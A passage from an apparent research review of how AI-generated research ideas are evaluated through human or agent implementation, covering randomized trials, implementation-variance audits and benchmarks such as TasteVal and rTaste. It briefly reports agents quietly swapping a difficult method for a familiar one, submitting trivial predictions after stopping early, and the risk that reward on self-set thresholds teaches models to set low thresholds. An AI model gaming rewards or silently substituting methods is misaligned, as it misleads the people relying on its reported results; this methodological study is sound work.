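| Overall | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Si and colleagues call the correlation of −0.32 for excitement moderately negative, but with 24 ideas a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.40 to be statistically significant, and none of the eight correlations is that large. The sample is also too small to rule out a useful positive relationship, because the 95% interval for the effectiveness of the model's ideas runs from about −0.25 to 0.54.

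Disagreement between reviewers also pulls correlations towards zero. In the earlier study, Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and tested whether one half's best and worst quarters of ideas matched the other half's scores. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Scores from two to four reviewers are therefore a very noisy measure even of what experts in general think of a proposal. The trial is fairly good evidence that such scores are a poor basis for choosing between individual ideas, but much weaker evidence that a proposal's text contains no information about how well the idea will work.

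### What random assignment can and cannot separate

Random assignment makes a skilled executor as likely to receive a human idea as a model's, apart from differences in topic. Differences in skill therefore tend to cancel when the team compares group averages, and the statistical test allows for any imbalance that remains by chance.

Differences between executors do not average out for an individual idea, because each idea had only one executor. If differences in executors' skill and luck move scores with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, their effect on the average of 24 projects has a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but their effect on a single project's score has a standard deviation of 1.2. If one project scores 5.3 and another 4.1, the whole gap could easily be due to the executors. The trial can't show whether 1.2 is the right figure, since that would take several executors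 working on the same idea.

One of the published projects shows how much an executor can contribute. A researcher had proposed making a language model behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. One copy of the model would screen each question, a second would avoid answering the risky ones, and a third would check the reply. The executor added software that tries different wordings of the prompts and keeps the best. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, where a lower score means better "forgetting", the system scored 31.7% without this tuning and 24.6% with it. Two simpler methods scored 26.7% and 29.7%, so on this test the idea beat them only because of the tuning. The proposal had suggested revising the prompts if early results were poor, so it is debatable how much credit belongs to the idea. The project scored 5.3 overall, the highest of the eight examples that Si and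 colleagues published.

Random assignment also doesn't remove any difference in how hard the two kinds of idea are to carry out. If the model's ideas were more fragile, or left more of the important decisions open, every executor would tend to do worse with them, which would lower their average. The trial therefore compares how well ideas from the two sources turn out when carried out by researchers like these with about 100 hours each, not how well they could turn out at best.

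### Weak points

Of the 66 people who began, 23 did not finish. Si and colleagues attribute one of these cases to the vague idea and the rest to personal reasons, but they don't report how many people dropped out of each group. This matters because people may be more likely to find a personal reason to stop when a project is going badly. If that happened more often with the model's ideas, the results from the 24 that remained would overstate their quality relative to the human ideas, and the reverse would understate it. Leaving out the vague idea slightly helps whichever source produced it. If it was the model's and would have received the lowest possible effectiveness score, including it would have lowered the model's average from 4.13 to 4.00. The 22 other missing projects could have a much larger effect.

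People spent an average of 112.6 hours on human ideas and 93.7 on the model's, or 17% less. The executors of the model's ideas may have stopped too early, but they were also more familiar with their topics (3.4 against 2.9 on a five-point scale) and had published more papers (a median of 11 against 5), so they may have needed less time. Correcting statistically for hours would be risky, because the idea itself can affect how long people spend on it. An executor who drops a planned study with human judges saves many hours, and one who loses faith in a method may stop improving it. The difference in effort would then be one way a weaker idea leads to a weaker result.

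The choice of human ideas probably put people at a disadvantage. Of the 49 researchers who wrote proposals, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The trial compared these fairly ordinary ideas with the best selected from a model's much larger pool. An online commenter, Thane, adds that researchers had little reason to give away their best ideas. Thane also argues that the executors' "small" changes may have required research taste. In Thane's view these changes helped the model more, because human authors would have made them anyway when carrying out their own ideas. The model's ideas did receive more dataset and metric changes, which fits this argument, but the logs show only the number of changes and not their effect on the scores. The loss of the six human studies favoured the human ideas.

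Reviewers also judged more than the method. The soundness question on the review form covers datasets, metrics and baselines, and whether the project is "well-executed". Soundness correlated with the overall score almost as strongly as effectiveness did (0.64 and 0.65), so a good method with a poor experiment plan could get a low overall score. This is fair if the idea means the whole proposal, including the experiment plan. The effectiveness score is a better guide to whether the prompting method works, though it is still a reviewer's opinion of the results and depends on the baselines that the executor ran.

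Prompting ideas are unusually easy to carry out. They need little code and no training, so a bug is less likely to go unnoticed than in a new optimizer. Executors probably matter more in other areas of machine learning, so a trial there would need more projects to reach the same precision. The AI-generated ideas also came from a 2024 model, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models' ideas compare with people's.

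### Rewarding a source or rewarding an idea

A laboratory could use the same design to compare two sources of ideas, such as a model before and after training. It would collect ideas from both, randomly assign them to people to carry out, and compare the average results. It could then use the comparison to decide which version to keep. This comparison would also be harder to game than reviewers' opinions of the proposals. In this trial, reviewers of the proposals favoured the source whose ideas did no better once carried out.

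Even this comparison needs a larger trial. If the true difference in effectiveness is the 0.66 points that Si and colleagues observed, a trial would need about 100 projects per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Human executors would need roughly 20,000 hours to carry out those projects, compared with about 4,400 in the original trial.

To train an ideator, the laboratory also needs to know which of its ideas to reward. The trial reduced the executors' influence by averaging over 24 model ideas, each carried out by a different executor. Reducing it as much for a single idea's score would take 24 executors for that idea, or 1,032 projects and more than 100,000 hours for all 43 ideas. Training can use noisier scores, such as those from one executor per idea, if it averages over a very large number of ideas, but 43 are far too few. Random assignment would at least keep the noise from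 systematically favouring particular ideas.

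## The same idea implemented many times

The randomised trial gave each idea to a single executor, so it can't show how much another executor's result would have differed. Measuring that requires implementing the same idea repeatedly. Ning and colleagues did this with AI agents, which made 3,048 attempts at programming ideas for 31 classification tasks. In each task, a program has to predict the category of every row in a table of data.

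In one early case, an agent wrote three programs for the same idea, which was to add new columns made by multiplying pairs of existing ones. The baseline classified 216 of 231 test rows correctly, and the three programs got 221, 217 and 212 right. A team would have adopted the idea if it had seen only the first program and dropped it if it had seen only the third. Those two programs differ in accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 6.9 that accounts for chance in which rows the test contains. The three programs differed in details that the specification left open, such as the learning rate and whether to multiply a column by itself.

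### How the audit works

Ning and colleagues write each specification as a card that lists what every program must do and what the executor may decide. The baseline is gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In the main part of the study, every task had four cards:

- Early stopping ends the training when accuracy on held-back data no longer improves.
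- Filtering drops uninformative columns.
- Whitening transforms the columns so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread.
- The RBF classifier replaces the trees with a support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between categories.

Two kinds of executor wrote the programs, both using DeepSeek Flash. The "Bounded" executor could call the model four times and repair its code twice. The "Agentic" executor read and edited files in an open session, typically over 11 turns.

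The largest round covered 18 tasks and went as follows:

1. For every card, each executor wrote five programs for choosing between ideas and twelve fresh programs for checking the choice.
2. An AI model reviewed each program twice for fidelity without seeing its score, and the team froze all the code.
3. The team scored the five programs on development data, used fixed rules to choose a card and its best program, and saved those choices.
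4. The team scored the programs on separate final data, with three seeds each, and compared the chosen program with the fresh ones for the same card.

Saving the choices in advance stopped anyone from adjusting a rule to suit the final results. The protection was incomplete because the team had already seen how earlier programs performed on the final data for 12 of the 18 tasks.

The main analysis keeps every attempt. Besides the 10% penalty for failed runs, it deducts 2% or 10% for programs that stray from their card. All 55 programs that ran out of time on their first seed came from one dataset, and 29 of them finished when the team re-ran them on a less busy computer. Some of the failures counted against ideas were therefore caused by neither the idea nor the code.

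### How much the programs differed

Among programs that the AI reviewer judged faithful, the standard deviation in accuracy between implementations of the same card was 1.17 points for the Bounded executor (95% interval 0.46 to 1.70) and 0.98 points for the Agentic one (0.58 to 1.40). Changing only the seed gave a standard deviation of about 0.45 points for both executors. Depending on the round and the executor, 69–83% of programs had the same accuracy with all three seeds. Even when a program scores the same with all three seeds, another implementation of the same card could easily score a point higher or lower.

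Some of this spread comes from small test sets. Ning and colleagues estimate that the random choice of test rows accounts for about a fifth of the observed variance between programs for the Bounded executor and a third for the Agentic one.

The spread also differs greatly between ideas. The table gives standard deviations in accuracy points, calculated from the published variances.

| Idea | Between programs, Bounded | Between programs, Agentic | Between seeds |
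|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| Filtering | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| RBF classifier | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Early stopping | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Early stopping holds back part of the training data, and the seed can determine which part, so it makes sense that its results depend on the seed. Whitening involves several numerical choices that the card doesn't specify. A laboratory that measured implementation variance on one kind of idea and assumed the same figure for every other kind could be badly wrong.

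Scores varied most for an RBF card on a dataset of hand gestures, where eight programs had a standard deviation of 13.7 points. Two of them scored 55.9%, while another scored 17.1%. The low-scoring program had a safety limit of 300 steps on its fitting procedure, and a re-run confirmed that it had hit this limit in all ten parts of the problem. Its other settings also differed, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. The card allowed such a limit, so the AI reviewer was right, by the card's wording, to call the program faithful.

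Even so, gains varied more between ideas than between programs implementing the same idea. In the largest round, differences between cards on the same task made up 88% of the variance in gains among faithful programs for the Bounded executor and 92% for the Agentic one. In an earlier round on 12 tasks, the figures were 59% and 85%. One program was therefore usually fairly good evidence of how its idea ranked among these four. But this share depends on which ideas are compared. Early stopping is easier to distinguish from a completely different classifier than four small changes to an optimizer are from each other.

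### Evidence for a program and evidence for an idea

Ning and colleagues measured how much better an idea looks when judged by its winning program. They chose the card with the highest average over five programs and kept that card's best program. The table shows the average gain over the baseline, in accuracy points.

| What the team measures | Bounded | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen program, development data | 0.72 | 1.48 |
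| Chosen program, final data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea, final data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The drop from the first row to the second includes ordinary luck with the development data, though it is not statistically significant for either executor. The drop from the second row to the third is the main result. The chosen program beat fresh implementations of its own idea by 0.38 points (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) with one executor and 0.45 points (0.05 to 1.12) with the other. Both rows use the final data, so luck with the development data can't explain this drop, and the chosen program was better than most programs for its idea. Programs that did well on the development data also tended to do well on the final data, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68 within cards.

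With only one program per idea, the chosen program still beat fresh ones by 0.27 and 0.21 points.

The difference on a typical task was much smaller than these averages, with a median of only 0.03 points for the Bounded executor and 0.02 for the Agentic one. For each executor, one task accounted for more than half of the total, with a difference of 3.5 points for Bounded and 5.7 for Agentic. Without that task, the averages fall to 0.20 and 0.14. Among ideas whose programs all ran and passed the fidelity review, removing one task cuts the Agentic average from 0.33 to 0.01. The effect is probably real, but it seems to consist of a few large differences and many negligible ones.

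The middle row of the table applies to a team that reuses the chosen program, and the bottom row to a team that implements the idea again. About 78% of the chosen program's gain with the Bounded executor, and 56% with the Agentic one, came from that specific program and would be lost in a new implementation. These percentages are rough because the total gains are uncertain.

When an automated research system builds on its best result by editing the winning code, it carries the implementation effect forward. If it instead passes on a written summary of the winning idea, the next executor starts again from an average program. Training on outcome reward is like passing on the summary, because it changes which ideas the ideator proposes and does not reuse the winning code.

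### One program, the average or the best

Ning and colleagues used four primary tests to find which scoring rule chooses the best idea. They measured each rule's loss, which is how far fresh programs for its chosen idea fall short of fresh programs for the best of the four ideas. Positive numbers in the table mean that averaging did better.

| Difference in loss, in accuracy points | Bounded | Agentic |
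|---|---|---|
| One program minus average of five | 0.00 (−0.42 to 0.34) | 0.14 (−0.01 to 0.31) |
| Best of three minus average of three | −0.14 (−0.59 to 0.29) | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.44) |

None of the four differences is close to significant after correction for multiple tests, but averaging may still help. One program and the average of five tied on 8 of the 18 tasks for the Bounded executor and 11 for the Agentic one, which left few tasks that could show a difference, and the intervals are consistent with a benefit of about a third of a point.

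Averaging made the choice more repeatable. Ning and colleagues split the twelve fresh programs for each card into two halves and checked how often a choice made from one half differed from the leader in the other. With one program per card, this happened 26% of the time for the Bounded executor and 19% for the Agentic one. With the average of five, those rates fell to 17% and 12%. Many of the changed choices were probably between ideas of nearly equal worth, where a mistake does little harm.

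Even a reliable way of choosing among four ideas can pick a bad one, because all four may be bad. Choosing by the average of five led to an idea worse than the baseline on 33% of tasks for the Bounded executor and 22% for the Agentic one. Allowing the rule to keep the baseline halved those figures, but the rule then rejected a useful idea on 28% and 17% of tasks, respectively.

Scoring an idea by its best program should favour ideas with variable results. With two programs, the best score equals their average plus half the gap between them, and the gap tends to be larger for a more variable idea. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best score is expected to exceed the idea's average by 0.56 standard deviations for two programs, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five. With the Bounded executor's standard deviations, the best of five programs would score about 2.5 points above average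 for whitening and 0.9 for the RBF classifier. Whitening would have the higher expected best score even if its average program were 1.5 points worse.

This is an advantage if the team keeps the winning program, because it can throw away the bad ones, but it is a bias if the team will have to implement the idea again. It is unclear how much harm the bias does in practice. Taking the best of three lost more than averaging in the earlier round, but it lost 0.8 points less with the Bounded executor on the six tasks added in the largest round. Neither result is significant. The bonus applies to each idea separately, while the final choice also depends on how far apart the ideas are.

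### How to divide a budget between programs and seeds

Suppose each program costs cₘ to write and check, and each run with a new seed costs cᵣ. A budget B pays for J programs with K seeds each, where

B = J · (cₘ + K · cᵣ)

Solving for J and substituting it into the variance formula from the theory section gives

variance = (σm² + σr²/K) · (cₘ + K · cᵣ) / B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on K. One is σm² · cᵣ · K, which grows with more seeds because they use up money that could have paid for programs. The other is σr² · cₘ / K, which shrinks because more seeds average out more noise. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal:

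K* = (σr/σm) · √(cₘ/cᵣ)

Running more seeds per program is worthwhile when runs are noisy or programs take a lot of work to write. This is a standard result from survey sampling, where a researcher decides how many towns to visit and how many people to interview in each.

Ning and colleagues measured costs in seconds. With the Bounded executor, writing a program and reviewing it twice took 35.25 seconds, and each seed took 13.79. The variances were 1.367 between programs and 0.211 between seeds, so

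K* = √(0.211/1.367) · √(35.25/13.79) = 0.39 × 1.60 = 0.63

The Agentic executor's figures give 0.88. Since every program needs at least one run, the best design in both cases is one seed per program. In the Bounded case, the time needed to run 12 programs with three seeds each is enough to run 18 programs with one seed each, which lowers the variance of the average from 0.120 to 0.088.

A second seed becomes worthwhile when cₘ/cᵣ exceeds 2σm²/σr², which is about 13 for the Bounded executor and 9.5 for the Agentic one. The actual cost ratios were only 2.6 and 3.7, so a second seed was not worthwhile for either. This differs between ideas, however. Almost all the measured variation for early stopping came from seeds, so extra seeds would help more than extra implementations. Extra seeds would have been wasted on the RBF classifier, which gave identical scores on all three.

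The case for running each program with only one seed should be stronger when training is expensive. If a program costs $5 to write and $50 to run, another seed for an old program costs $50. A new program with one run costs $55, so sampling a new implementation as well as a new seed costs only 10% more. A second seed per program would be worth buying only if the seed variance were more than 20 times the implementation variance.

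The rule minimises the uncertainty about one idea's average, but a team choosing between ideas can also save money by writing extra programs only for the leading ones. Ning and colleagues tried writing one program per card, then increasing only the top two cards to five programs each, which takes 12 programs instead of the 20 needed to give every card five. With the Agentic executor, the average loss was 0.41 points with one program per card, 0.32 with this method and 0.27 with five programs for every card. With the Bounded executor, the three losses were almost the same.

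### Do the results extend to other executors and larger tasks?

The datasets are small enough for a laptop-class processor to handle. One test set has 54 rows, and on six of the 18 tasks the baseline was already at least 98.8% accurate, which left little room for improvement. The four families of ideas are textbook techniques that were almost certainly in DeepSeek Flash's training data, so it was probably less likely to misinterpret them than a new proposal.

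The fidelity reviews are another weak point, because the same model wrote the programs and reviewed them. The reviewer caught every planted violation, but these were obvious, such as empty programs and programs for a different card. Its two reviews agreed on more than 98% of ordinary programs, but this could mean that it made the same mistakes twice.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) compared two stronger executors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3. Each model proposed ideas for three past data-science competitions, then implemented both its own ideas and the other's. The two executors' scores were identical for 25 of the 66 ideas and within 0.25σ of each other for 58, where σ is the standard deviation of the score changes that ideas produced on a task. Ideas that specified exact settings gave the same result whichever model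 implemented them.

In the few large disagreements, the idea often didn't specify an important choice, such as which extra data to use. In others, one implementation failed. For example, an executor set its own time limit, stopped training early and submitted a trivial prediction.

This is good evidence that the results of precise, small changes to working code depend little on the executor, but it is weaker evidence about close decisions. Half of the ideas in Bansal and colleagues' main dataset were meant to make the score worse, which widens σ and makes 0.25σ a generous margin. Many ideas changed the score by less than that, so a small difference between executors could turn a gain into a loss. With one program per executor, the comparison also can't separate a difference between the models from ordinary variation between programs.

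It is harder to find repeated implementations of one idea on larger training tasks. The closest is a benchmark by Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, which uses a public competition to train a small language model, GPT-2, as fast as possible. The competition cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3 on eight high-end processors, and Muon came out of it. In each of 19 tasks, an agent receives one record-holder's code and a description of the next improvement. Its score is the fraction of the speedup it recovers:

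(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reaches 9, it scores 0.5. Because every improvement is known to work, the benchmark can be used as is to calibrate an executor. Agents built on models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini struggled even when given detailed descriptions, but those models are long out of date, and newer ones may have been trained on the record-holders' code.

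*AlphaLab* (2026) describes agents that search for better ways to train a small language model. GPT-5.2 repeated one stage of this search five times from the same starting point, running 50 experiments each time. The best losses averaged 0.994 bits per byte, with a standard deviation of 0.025. Each search generated its own ideas and code, so the standard deviation doesn't isolate the variance due to implementation. In the main comparison, 38% of GPT-5.2's experiments failed because of changes in the programming library, so those failures aren't evidence against the ideas being tested.

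### Many analysts, one dataset

Social scientists ran a similar experiment with people before AI agents made it easy. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked them whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

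The teams disagreed less than that range suggests. Half of the estimates lay between 1.21 and 1.39, and the highest was barely informative, with an interval from 0.11 to 79. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Most teams roughly agreed on the size of the effect but disagreed on whether the evidence for it was strong enough.

Between them, the teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of variables, such as a player's position or height. Neither the teams' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of their work readily explained why their results differed. Some teams adjusted for a player's club and league, which may have made their results non-significant. Some analysts saw this as a mistake rather than a reasonable choice, because the data recorded only each player's current club, while the red cards came from his whole career. People auditing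 research code face the same difficulty in deciding which differences count as errors.

AI analysts also disagree. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, including the football one. The researchers specified the exact quantity to estimate, and an AI auditor rejected a third of the runs. Estimates of how television news affects the match between people's policy views and their ideology still ranged from negative to positive among the analyses that passed. Part of this variation was deliberate, because the researchers used a setting that makes the models' output more random. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about one set of stock-market data and disagreed about as much as human teams had.

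Bertran and colleagues also changed the instructions. Telling an agent to search for supporting evidence had a much larger effect than telling it that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, which made only a modest difference. Between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected many, but not all, of the biased analyses. Information about which result a user wants could distort an executor's test of a research idea in the same way, so it is safer to give executors neutral instructions and hide who proposed each idea.

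The analysts in these studies received a question and chose their own method, so less was fixed in advance than with Ning and colleagues' cards. Their disagreement is therefore closer to what a team should expect from a vague specification. Agents vary less when they receive a written method. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents reproduced the results of 20 social-science papers three times each. The grades for more than 80% of the tables differed by at most one step between attempts, although individual numbers varied more.

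Bertran and colleagues tested this by giving their AI analysts one human team's documented method for the football analysis and letting them depart from it when they saw a reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result, and the choices the team had not documented did not change the conclusion. The same test would work for a research idea. If several executors get similar results from one specification, the choices it leaves open probably have little effect on those executors' results. If the results differ widely, comparing the programs can show which choices the specification still needs to fix. A checklist prepared in advance may miss some of these choices. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses did not fit their predefined categories, and at least one of these unlisted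 decisions changed a conclusion.

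## Benchmarks that give every idea the same executor

If each researcher also writes the code, a good score may reflect good programming rather than a good idea. Several recent projects therefore split the work between the system under test, which proposes experiments in words and interprets the results, and one fixed agent, which writes and runs all the code. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses this split to train a small model to propose changes that a separate "Implementer" programs. Two benchmarks from October 2026, TasteVal and rTaste, use the same split to measure research judgment.

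### How TasteVal divides the work

TasteVal supplies the research problem, so it measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results, but not how well it chooses problems. Jaffe and Sherburn keep its 8 open-ended tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published a similar one as an example. In that task, a model must select 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The selection is judged by how well a small model trained on it predicts good text.

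The Researcher, the person or model under test, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, programs the experiment, runs it on one H100 processor and writes a report. In the published example, the Researcher asks for a simple baseline that gives each language an equal share of the tokens. The one-paragraph description specifies the order of the documents, the seed for shuffling them and what to do when a language runs out of text.

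| Information | Researcher | Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, training data and validation data | Sees it | Sees it |
| Code for the experiments | Hidden | Writes it |
| Validation scores | Sees them | Sees them |
| Test data, test scores and scoring code | Hidden | Sees them |

The Coder isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model. It may not change what the Researcher asked for, fill in significant gaps, run experiments of its own or suggest explanations. If an important detail is missing, the Coder marks the experiment as failed and reports what was missing. Two other AI models enforce this division of work. One rejects descriptions that dictate code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other rejects reports that contain research advice or test scores. These rules are meant to prevent the kind of drift that Trehan and Chopra saw, in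 which an agent quietly replaced a difficult method with a familiar one.

A run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who used the same Coder under the same limits and had no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

### The compute multiplier

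TasteVal's main measure is how much computing a Researcher needs to reach a given score:

compute multiplier = expert's processor hours / model's processor hours

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever run ended lower. Suppose the expert finishes at 1.0 after 40 hours, and the model passes 1.0 after 20 hours on its way to 1.5. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes at 0.5 after 40 hours, and the expert passed 0.5 after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average over six runs per task and then over tasks. They compare the oldest and newest models with another model of similar age and convert the result to the human scale.

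The last column of the table shows how far the final score rose above a naive baseline, relative to the best expert.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
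| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half the experts' compute to reach the same score, but its final scores were only 14% better. A run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

The intervals are wide mainly because a model's multiplier can vary enormously between tasks. They also treat the human results as fixed, which ignores the chance that the experts did unusually well or badly. With a lower limit of 1.15, that omission makes the claim that Opus 5.5 beats the experts less secure than the interval suggests. However, Jaffe and Sherburn set a demanding standard by comparing the average of the model's runs with the best human attempt.

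Few of the winning ideas were new. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions that models chose as their final answers, and every component in them already existed in the literature. Most of the stronger ones combined known methods. The Coder has probably seen code for many of those methods, so TasteVal may depend less on its Coder than a benchmark of unfamiliar ideas would.

### What happens without the split, or with another Coder

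A Researcher that can't see the code might miss something important. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. The ratio of the second score to the first is 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so the split didn't noticeably lower this model's score, but a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Despite the similar scores, the model did about three times as many training runs on its own and scored its work about half as often.

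This check provides little evidence about how a different Coder would change the results, because Opus 4.8 did the coding in both conditions. Jaffe and Sherburn say that another Coder could change both the individual multipliers and the trend over time, and they refer to a sensitivity appendix, which varies the comparison runs, the statistical fit and the computing budget. The ranking of models changes little, with a correlation of at least 0.97 between the rankings at 10 hours and at 40. But the appendix doesn't test another Coder, so it's unknown whether the ranking depends on this one.

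The closest available test is in *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which compared its own system for managing research ideas with the strongest rival on five tasks that involve making programs faster. Both systems passed their ideas to the same coding agent. With the original agent, AIM led by 1.6 points on average. When Claude Code replaced that agent in both systems, AIM still did at least as well as the rival on every task, but its average lead fell to 0.9 points. Most of the lead came from one task on which the rival's score had a standard error of more than 3 points, so the narrowing may be due to chance.

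### rTaste

Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, let models choose their own questions. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, once as a single agent and once as a team of copies. For each paper, the models proposed five small experiments, set a threshold for each result, gave the probability of passing it, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. On one paper, Opus 5.5's provider refused the single agent's requests, which left 415 experiments instead of 420.

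The same two executors, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, carried out proposals from all six models. Each executor saw the paper and one proposal, but not the proposal's author, rank or forecast, and had one processor for at most 45 minutes. When part of a proposal couldn't be done as written, the executor made the smallest change that kept the question the same and recorded that change. TasteVal's Coder would instead have returned the proposal to the Researcher.

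Kanke then deleted the results and ran each program again on a clean machine. Of the 415 experiments, 412 produced a result. In 403 of the 407 cases where both the original and rerun values were available, they were on the same side of the threshold. Rerunning the code can expose results that it didn't produce, but can't expose bugs that recur in every run.

Three AI auditors therefore judged whether each program was faithful to its proposal, whether the evidence was valid and how valuable the experiment was. In a test with ten planted defects, a majority of them caught eight and flagged none of the originals. On ordinary programs, they agreed poorly about faithfulness. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.09 and 0.32 for each pair of auditors. For validity, it was between 0.44 and 0.66.

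The auditors and two separate novelty judges together rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound (both faithful and valid), valuable and new. The models were much worse at predicting which of their experiments these would be. A model's top choice was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. Picking the experiment the model had written first did about as well, trailing the top choice by 3 percentage points (interval −8 to 15). The auditors had seen the results and tended to prefer experiments that had passed their threshold, so their ratings partly reflect how the experiments turned out.

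Kanke scored the forecasts by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often experiments passed on the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model, which had seen only the paper and the five proposals, was about as accurate as the agent that had done the reading and planning. This may be a side effect of the design, since a proposal complete enough for a separate executor also gives an outside forecaster most of what its author knew.

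The auditors judged 18% of the programs from one executor, Opus 5.5, unsound, against 3% of those from the other, GPT-6.1 Sol. The executors worked on different experiments, and both models were also among the auditors, so the choice of executor may not explain the whole gap. Kanke limited the gap's effect on comparisons between models by alternating the executors. Over seven papers, every model had one executor for four papers and the other for three, so the gap could make two models' overall shares of unsound programs differ by only about 2 percentage points. On a single paper, it could make them differ by 15 points.

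### What a shared executor removes and what it leaves

With a shared executor, a model cannot score well just by writing better code. In rTaste, the programs for GPT-6 Luna's proposals were sound as often as those for GPT-6.1 Sol's, but 38% of Luna's sound experiments answered their question, compared with 74% of Sol's. Since the same two executors wrote the code for both models, the difference probably comes from the proposals. In TasteVal, Opus 5.0's multiplier rose as the Researcher's thinking increased across four levels, while the Coder stayed the same.

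Even a shared executor implements some ideas better than others. The strongest Researchers in TasteVal are newer than the Coder, so they may propose experiments that it can't program well. The Coder's mistakes also use up the Researcher's budget. Suppose a Researcher needs 20 hours of useful computing to match a score that took the expert 40 hours. If the Coder wastes another 5 hours on faulty runs, the multiplier falls from 2.0 to 1.6. A Researcher can avoid this by proposing experiments that the Coder handles easily, which is sensible within the benchmark but may be the wrong choice with a better executor.

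The score also depends on how clearly the Researcher writes. The experts had 5.6 descriptions rejected per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and three-quarters of the experts' rejections were for leaving out too much. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing, which suggests that they were learning what the monitor and the Coder needed. Rejected descriptions use no processor time, so they have little direct effect on the multiplier. Still, a Claude model both writes the code and judges whether a description is clear enough, which could give Claude Researchers an advantage that no one has measured.

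Clarity is part of an idea's quality, and the benchmark should reward it, if the idea includes everything its author wrote down. But if the aim is to find the best underlying method, clarity is a confound, because an expert's good plan would score too low if it were poorly described.

The same executor can implement an idea well in one attempt and poorly in another. Jaffe and Sherburn measured some of the noise when testing whether models can predict results. They ran 24 experiments nine times each with new training seeds, but they say they did not estimate the noise from the Coder's programming. In the main results, each of a model's six runs on a task involves new programs, so the intervals include this variation, mixed with differences in the Researcher's decisions. In rTaste, each proposal normally had only one implementation.

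Opus 5.5 proposed nearly 1,000 experiments in its 42 runs, so the effects of lucky and unlucky programs should largely average out in its overall score, but they can still affect the result of a single experiment.

This limits the rewards a laboratory could base on the design. Rewarding a whole TasteVal run would be fairly robust to unlucky programs, but the Researcher would get one score for about 24 experiments, with no indication of which ones deserved credit. At $282 per run, 10,000 runs would cost $2.8 million. Rewarding each experiment separately would give more feedback, but the executor's weaknesses would fully affect each reward.

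rTaste's thresholds would be a poor reward because the proposer sets them. In one case, four agents or teams tested essentially the same hypothesis, and all three reviewers thought that all four results supported it. Three had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. A reward for passing would teach a model to set low thresholds.

### Whether better coding agents would end the problem

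Coding agents keep improving, and an executor that never made mistakes would stop good ideas from failing because of bugs. Good evidence supports this part of the argument. The executors in rTaste got results from 397 of 415 proposals on the first attempt. Earlier in 2026, Si and colleagues found that GPT-5 could run only 42% of another model's ideas on one task. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is large. When Bansal and colleagues gave the same ideas to two recent models, the precisely specified ideas came out the same with either model.

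Variation between working programs may be harder to remove. In an earlier round of Ning and colleagues' audit, on 12 tasks, the standard deviation between faithful programs was 2.16 accuracy points for the restricted executor and 0.93 for the one that could edit files freely. The two figures were much closer in the largest round. Both executors used the same underlying model, so these results show the effect of more freedom, not of a more capable coder.

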